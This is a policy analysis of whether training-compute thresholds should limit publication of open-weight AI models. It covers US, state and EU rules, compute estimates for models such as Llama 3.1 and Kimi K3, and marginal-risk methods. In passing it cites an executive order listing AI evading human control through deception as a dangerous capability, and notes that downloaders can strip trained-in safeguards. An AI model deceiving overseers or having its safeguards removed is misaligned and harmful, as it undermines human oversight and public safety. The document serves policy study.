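# Should training-compute thresholds restrict the release of open-weight AI models?

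## What 10^26 FLOP measures and what laws attach to it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Google, Meta and Mistral have all published such models. The companies behind the best-known chatbots mostly keep their models closed, so outsiders can use them only through a service. Since 2023, several governments have written rules that single out models by the amount of computation used to train them, on the theory that the largest training runs produce the most capable and therefore most dangerous models. Whether exceeding a compute threshold should also limit a developer's freedom to publish a model is a separate question, which lawmakers have handled differently in different rules.

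### Weights and operations

A trained model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs". Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly feed data through the model, score the output with an algorithm, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, treats the weights as the core of the system because they are harder to reproduce than the rest of it. Competitors can often read about a model's architecture and supporting code in public documents, or work them out, but they need thousands of advanced chips and months of running time to produce comparable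 weights.

A developer that has published a model's weights can post a better version but cannot remove the old one from other people's disks. Anyone with ordinary equipment can store, copy and send the file, and the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that after even one leak it would be difficult to stop the file from spreading. The agency was considering theft of closed models, but a public download link has the same effect faster. The operator of a closed model, by contrast, can fix a fault, tighten a filter or close a customer's account. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into them, a risk that both the export rule and the executive order mention.

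A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is a total above which a legal duty or restriction applies. The total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Biden's order used both measures, with a threshold for models based on total operations and one for computing clusters based on a theoretical peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

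The export rule shows how to calculate training compute. Passing one data point forward through a neural network layer with N weights takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes another 4N. Training therefore requires 6N operations per data point, or 6ND for D data points. By that formula, training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26. The same model would need some 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. Legislators use the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy for a model's ability. The count excludes the computation used when people run the finished model.

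The most relevant measures are the two federal ones already named, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), three later state laws and the European Union's AI Act. They set similar compute thresholds but attach very different consequences to crossing them.

| Measure | Line | What a developer above it owes | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023; revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the government | Untouched |
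| SB 1047, California (2024; vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, tests, audits | Conditioned on a risk assessment |
| SB 53, California (2025) | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Public disclosure, incident reports | Allowed, with disclosure |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025; amended 2026) | As SB 53, large developers only | Much as SB 53 | Allowed, with disclosure |
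| Illinois law (2026) | Scope shared with the other two states | The same, plus audits | Allowed, with disclosure |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | Allowed, but open-source relief ends |
| AI Diffusion Framework (2025; never enforced) | 10^26 operations | Export licence for closed weights | Exempt |

### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

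The order of October 30, 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to demand information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", using the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial capacity for national defence. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the order applied a much simpler test than capability, requiring companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

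For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can learn a lot about pathogens from a relatively small training run. So even the first American rule had two thresholds, because its drafters did not trust one number for every field.

Companies above either threshold had to report to the government their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. These requirements did not restrict publication, so a company that filed its reports could still post the weights. The questions about protecting weights from theft would have had little relevance to a developer that planned to publish them.

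The order asked only for advice on open weights specifically. It cited both security risks and "substantial benefits to innovation", and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restrictions. President Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 instead uses a classified benchmark of cyber capability to determine which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

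### SB 1047 and a condition on release

California came closest to making the freedom to release a model depend on a compute threshold. The bill that passed in August 2024 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the compute figure every year, while the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation. As chips became cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million, and the law would no longer have covered it. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation concerned with AI risk, said in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that no model then available reached the threshold.

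Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or harms of similar gravity. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not make the model available for commercial or public use if an unreasonable risk remained that the model or a derivative would cause such harm. Compute thus determined which developers had to test, but release depended on the assessed risk. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, describing an earlier draft, stated that open developers could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that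 it lacked highly hazardous capabilities.

The wording was the same for open and closed developers, but it burdened open developers more because of derivatives. These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered after training by means other than fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The developer of a closed model decides which derivatives will exist, whereas a developer who published weights had to judge before release what strangers might make of them and take reasonable care that the results would not enable catastrophe.

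Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on all the duties of its developer. Below the operations figure, responsibility stayed with the original developer. But the text counted a smaller fine-tune as a derivative only if it also cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that smaller fine-tunes costing $10 million or less were neither new covered models nor derivatives. The original developer still had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards.

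The "full shutdown" duty alarmed open developers most. Before starting to train a model, a developer had to have a way to halt it promptly. Nobody can halt copies on other people's machines, so a requirement to halt every copy would have amounted to a ban on open weights above the threshold. The final text avoided this by limiting the shutdown to training itself and to models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer, which excluded weights that others had downloaded. Open developers still had to make the judgement about unreasonable risk, and they faced financial penalties if they got it wrong. For a first violation that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model that qualified, the first penalty could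 reach about $10 million.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the key question was whether to base regulation on cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people would use a system, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He agreed, however, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

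Newsom's objection that the bill regulated compute rather than risk is only partly right, since its restriction on release did depend on assessed risk. His objection about small models is stronger. The bill required no testing below its compute threshold, so it would not have covered the kind of biological model that Biden's order covered above 10^23 operations. His objection that the bill ignored context applies less to open weights, because a developer that publishes them cannot know the setting in which people will use them. Newsom did not mention open weights, so his veto did not settle any question about them.

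### Compute and revenue in three state laws

A year later California adopted a lighter law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, dates it to September 29, 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to December 19. The two laws differed markedly at first, but New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made her approval conditional on an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and brought the state into line with California. Illinois enacted a third law on the same pattern in mid-2026.

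These laws combine a compute threshold with the size of the company. California defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model above 10^26 operations, and places additional duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. The RAISE Act applies only to large frontier developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. SB 1047 had used a model's training cost where these laws use the developer's revenue, and the change matters particularly for open-weight developers. A non-profit laboratory that trained a very large model on donated computing time and published it would have only the lighter duties in California and none under New York's act, while a technology giant that published an identical model would face the full set in both states.

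The laws mostly require developers to disclose information. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), developers must publish their safety protocols, including risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents to the state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes state legislation as converging on published safety frameworks. Illinois adds what the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* calls an "audit layer". Fines are modest for companies of this size. Bloomberg Government reports that they are capped at $1 million in California, and in New York at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

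SB 53 does not include SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so publishing weights requires the same transparency report as launching a paid service. The developer then decides whether to release the weights, and could do so even after disclosing worrying test results. It would break the law if it misdescribed those results or ignored its own framework. A large developer that has promised in writing to withhold weights above some level of danger faces a penalty if it releases them anyway, so the strictness of the limit depends on what each company has promised.

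### The European presumption

The GW Regulatory Studies Center believes the three state laws together pull American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets a threshold ten times lower and uses it differently. Article 51 creates a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models with high-impact capabilities, and presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to the class, using criteria that include benchmark results and number of users.

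Below the threshold, open-source developers are exempt from some duties. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on architecture and usage. If the provider is based outside the Union, it also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary. Open-weight models whose licences restrict use or modification do not qualify for any of these exemptions.

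The relief ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. Its provider must then supply the full documentation and, under Article 55, evaluate the model with adversarial tests, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not forbid publishing the weights of such a model, but the provider must keep mitigating risks after release, when the software runs on machines it cannot see. A recital to the Act states that early notification is especially valuable for models intended for open release, because compliance measures become harder to carry out once the weights are public.

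These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also allows it to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the closest the Act comes to a power over release. This would work against a closed model at any time, but against an open-weight model only before publication, because withdrawing the model later removes the official download page but not the copies already made. Article 51 tasks the Commission with amending the threshold by delegated act (secondary legislation under powers in the Act) as algorithms and hardware improve.

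### The export rule that spared open weights

Only one of these measures, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, used 10^26 to directly restrict where weights could go, and it exempted published weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained on more than 10^26 operations. Officials were to deny applications for most destinations by default. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or eighteen partner countries and territories, provided that they stored the weights securely and outside the places of greatest concern, such as China. The rule also applied to closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

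A developer could therefore need the government's permission to place a closed model in an overseas data centre, but not to publish the same weights online for anyone to download. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the exemption on the grounds that it knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and that it assessed the best open models as less powerful than the best closed ones. It also concluded that the benefits, including safety research by small independent groups and translation tools built by small firms, outweighed the risks "for now". The exemption reflected how far open models trailed closed ones in early 2025, and the agency left open the possibility of revisiting it.

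Open models could also raise the export-control threshold for closed ones. The rule exempted a closed model if its training had used fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced open model on a set of common benchmarks. If someone had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer have been controlled, since nobody has a reason to steal a model weaker than one they can download. The rule also specified that this figure should not fall as algorithms improved, so that exporters could rely on it.

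Two further provisions dealt with models built on other models. The first let a company fine-tune published weights and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) The second covered distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data and, unless the other model's weights were public, the operations used to train that model.

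Companies were to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, but it never bound anyone. That month the agency announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a legislation database entry, now marks it as defunct.

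## How well training compute tracks what a model can do

A model's published parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) are usually enough to estimate which side of a compute threshold it falls on. The export rule's arithmetic gives training compute as C ≈ 6ND. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most of the weights sit in sub-networks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token.

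### Estimates for open-weight models

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the European and American thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published that December, uses only 37 billion parameters per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about a third of the European threshold. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, gives figures that imply a similar total.

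Moonshot published Kimi K3, a much larger successor to K2, in July 2026. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, but no token count. The table therefore shows how much compute K3 would have needed if it had been trained on as many tokens as K2, and how many tokens would have brought its training compute to 10^26.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) |
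|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, on K2's token count | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3, at the US threshold | 104 billion | 160 trillion (required) | 10^26 |

K3 would cross the European threshold if it were trained on 16 trillion tokens, so its training compute is probably close to that threshold or somewhat above it. To reach the American threshold in pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text), Moonshot would have needed ten times as much data as it used for K2. Yet K3's scores are close to those of the leading closed models of the same month.

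| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, Elo rating) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 | 1354 |
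| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

Moonshot ran many of the tests itself and always set K3 to maximum reasoning effort, so the scores probably make K3 look better than it is. In *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. He cited an unofficial Epoch Capabilities Index score, which combines results from many benchmarks and placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

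Estimates of the compute used to train those closed models are mostly guesswork. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post put Opus 4.8 at 650 billion active parameters, but the same commenter had guessed 65 billion for K3, well below the real figure. The comparison with Llama is more certain. Unless Moonshot trained K3 on more than 60 trillion tokens, K3 took less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, a far weaker model that is two years older, so compute alone would rank the two in the wrong order.

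### The case for a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds but concede that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". Their argument has three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, along regular curves known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and more capable models can do more damage when they are misused or fail. Each step holds only loosely. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities appear to arrive in jumps. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself.

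Training compute has practical advantages as a basis for a threshold. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before they start, when no one can yet test the model. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. A developer who cuts compute to evade the threshold while keeping the same algorithm ends up with a weaker model, whereas a developer can often adjust a benchmark score without changing much else. The threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford runs large enough to reach it. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming cheap chip rental.

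They conclude that crossing a threshold should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They would allow some precautions to start at the threshold if the developer can drop them when tests show they are unnecessary. For open weights, that reasoning could support delaying publication until testing is complete, but not a ban based on training compute alone.

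Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that current thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. The two models differ less in compute than in size, because Meta trained Llama on far more text (about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon). Llama 3 8B still took only a fifth of Falcon's compute by the 6ND formula.

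Heim and Koessler answered that Hooker raises relevant problems but misdescribes the laws, which mostly use thresholds to trigger reporting and tests. That is a good defence of the laws they were discussing, Biden's order and the EU AI Act. It does little to support a threshold that would restrict publication, because training compute alone would then determine whether a model could be released, and each of the weaknesses below would matter more.

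### Better algorithms and better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much more efficient training has become. They paired published training recipes with public text datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Judging by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or tenfold roughly every three and a half years. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

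Moonshot claims a faster rate for its own work, reporting in its model card that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, which came out a year earlier. At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in two and a half years. On either estimate, a capability that requires 10^26 operations today will require 10^25 before the end of 2030.

Chinese developers also had a reason to use compute efficiently, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Some of the strongest open-weight models therefore come from the companies that have worked hardest to get more out of each operation, and a compute threshold is a particularly poor guide to what those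 models can do.

Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as ordinary progress rather than evasion, and expect them to gradually make training compute a weaker proxy for capability. That distinction is fair when judging developers' intent, but the reason a model needed so little compute doesn't matter to someone deciding whether it is safe to publish.

### Capability that comes from elsewhere

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that another developer used. Mowshowitz believes that Moonshot trained K3 partly on outputs from Anthropic's Claude, though he thinks this explains only some of its quality. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The 6ND formula counts the compute used to train the student model on such data, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. The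 export rule tried to close this gap by adding some of the teacher's compute to the student's total, but a developer who buys outputs from a closed model cannot know how much compute went into it.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model far more than the compute it uses would suggest. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, and in the largest ordinary case they knew of it took 14 percent. A model trained with 10^25 operations could therefore perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^26, while its recorded total barely increased.

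Their answer is to allow for such gains when setting the threshold and to test the improved model. This works best for closed models, whose developers know what improvements they have made. Outsiders can keep improving an open-weight model after its release. For instance, the coding company Cursor built Composer 2 by giving Kimi K2.5 further pre-training and a large amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to a Kimi team message that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

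Inference compute, the computation spent when a model is used, is even harder to fit into a training threshold. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress sped up around the time developers began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning. These changes came too close together for Epoch to separate their effects cleanly. Epoch found no acceleration on one coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

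Extra inference compute helps models on both sides of a threshold, so it does not by itself make a larger model weaker than a smaller one. But a model's abilities can improve after publication, because someone who downloads the weights can use more compute on each task than the developer did in testing.

### Missed dangers and harmless models above the line

Small specialised models are the clearest case of a danger that a general threshold misses. Biden's order covered biological models starting at 10^23 operations, which would cost about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, an amount a university laboratory could afford. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous, and would leave them partly to other regulation. A separate threshold for biology helps, but someone has to identify each dangerous field in advance.

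General models such as K3 can also fall below the threshold. A rule restricting publication above 10^26 would not have applied to K3, even if tests found that a model of its strength gave serious help to attackers. A threshold of 10^25 might cover K3, but it would certainly cover Llama 3.1 405B and other older models that newer ones have overtaken. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) already judged in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the European threshold captured previous-generation models that probably posed no systemic risk.

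The number of models above each threshold is also growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. They projected that the world's total AI computing would grow by a median of about 4.1-fold a year. They then estimated the share that would go to training released models and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

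| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

These totals include closed models, so a restriction on publishing weights would apply to far fewer models. Kumar and Manning also warn that their totals are not counts of regulated models, since some developers will not sell in Europe or America and some companies will modify existing models. The forecast assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute among models much as they have in the past. If they shift more compute to inference, fewer models will exceed the thresholds than forecast, and some models below them could be very capable.

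### What counts as training

The 6ND estimate covers a single pre-training run, but a recital to the EU AI Act also includes the compute used for synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training and because measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical.

A year later Heim, Erben and two colleagues took a broader view in the Joint Research Centre study. They recommend counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They note that DeepSeek spent roughly a fifth of R1's compute budget on post-training, a share they would not have expected a year earlier.

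Whether K3 exceeds the European threshold may depend on what counts as training compute. If it was trained on as many tokens as K2, its pre-training would come to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. If post-training then made up a fifth of the total, as it did for R1, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over it. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot also trained nine teacher models and distilled them into the final one, so an auditor would have to decide whether to count the teachers' training too.

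There is no standard way to measure training compute. Developers can estimate it from the model, as the 6ND formula does, or from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and the fraction of peak speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues would require both figures and investigate large disagreements. They would also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, which would flag efficient developers as well as dishonest ones. They warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design around it.

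They propose raising the European threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year, and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run could keep it current. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of that kind would capture a stable 14 to 16 new models a year.

A threshold that rises as models get larger suits a regulator with limited staff who wants to see what is coming. It is a poor way to decide which weights are safe to publish, because a model does not become less useful to an attacker when someone else trains a larger one. To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. Erben and colleagues recognise reasons to move it in either direction, and add that better defences might justify raising it. If the European threshold were raised to 10^26 today, the rule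 would stop covering Llama 3.1 405B and almost certainly K3.

### How fast a fixed threshold ages

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, also called pre-training loss, of 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5. To calculate it, a tester runs the model over text it did not see in training, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so a perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

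*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would match the previous three and a half years of improvement in about six months.

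This does not mean that a fixed threshold now becomes outdated seven times as fast. If OpenAI used more compute, its new models passed 10^26 operations by a wider margin and the threshold worked as intended. Only greater efficiency would let later models reach the same loss while staying below the threshold. The evidence is also limited because the test text came only from OpenAI's own code.

On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break occurred because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put idle computing capacity to use. On that account, much of the jump was catching up, and progress should not continue at the same rate. The METR analysis is still a reason to avoid long gaps between reviews. SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset its threshold once a year,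 and the whole change in OpenAI's models took less than a year.

### Perplexity as an alternative

OpenAI's chief scientist released the figures to support a proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Labs could agree on limits and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity has an advantage over an operation count because it reflects gains from better data and algorithms as well as from more compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point and calls the measure "directionally much better than just compute".

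Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4 and offered to collaborate on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. For example, a limit based on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as nearly the same model. According to Lorica, Kaplan also says that any limit on pre-training would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could meanwhile find better ways to train models.

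Pachocki and Kaplan discuss how fast the leading labs should advance, not who may publish weights. Perplexity would have a practical advantage for open-weight models, because outsiders can measure it on any base model they can download, whereas for training compute they depend largely on what the developer discloses. But a regulator can know a planned operation count before training starts, while it could not know the exact perplexity until afterward. It would also have to keep the test text secret so that developers could not train on it. A low perplexity would also be weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, since the measure averages over every token in the text.

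## What releasing weights adds to the danger, and whether tests can decide

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the danger that the release adds to what people could already do with existing tools and models. To estimate it, an assessor has to compare a world in which the weights are public with one in which they are not. Neither an operation count nor a perplexity score measures this risk. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger, however much compute went into it.

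### Marginal risk step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a computer security method to estimate marginal risk in six steps. One of its worked examples is the use of AI models to find software security flaws automatically.

1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. Here, lone hackers, small groups or state-backed teams use a model to search for flaws they can exploit.
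2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Attackers already have fuzzing tools, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to close all of them.
3. Establish what defences exist. Companies layer their protections, scan their own code with the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 the team knew of no malicious users who had succeeded at this with an open model. Closed models were not clearly safer, because a developer who monitors customers cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from an engineer trying to fix them.
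5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders can run the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis holds only if defenders keep getting the best tools and use them, and if better models do not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

The team concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same method gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had made these much easier for amateurs to produce, and the available defences were weak. Many such models run on a phone or laptop, so a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would almost certainly not cover the models with the clearest evidence of added harm.

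The low estimate for software flaws depends heavily on the assumption in the sixth step, which has since weakened. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early expert polling that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. If the balance shifts towards attackers, a developer who published weights relying on the 2024 estimate cannot take them back. Evidence about today's models is therefore a weak basis for an irreversible decision about the next model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover risks nobody has thought of, and that it is not a complete guide to release decisions because it does not weigh risks against benefits.

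Comparing each model only with those already published also hides how small increases in risk add up. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, the chance would end up 2.6 times as high, although no single release had looked alarming. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without any language model, would show the total increase, but it would also attribute to a new model dangers that withholding it could no longer prevent.

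### How NTIA used the method

In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that Biden had asked for advice in his order, adopted a strict version of this test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It counted a risk as marginal only if published weights raised it above the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. The agency added that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to publish another.

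NTIA considered three policies. The government could restrict the publication of weights, with measures such as a ban, licensing or compulsory staged release. It could monitor the field and build the capacity to respond. Or it could accept openness, or promote it with subsidies and procurement rules. Restriction might keep dangerous tools from attackers and rival states, but it would slow safety research and could push investment abroad. It would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing. A hands-off policy would burden developers least but leave the government poorly informed. NTIA chose monitoring and kept restriction as an option for later.

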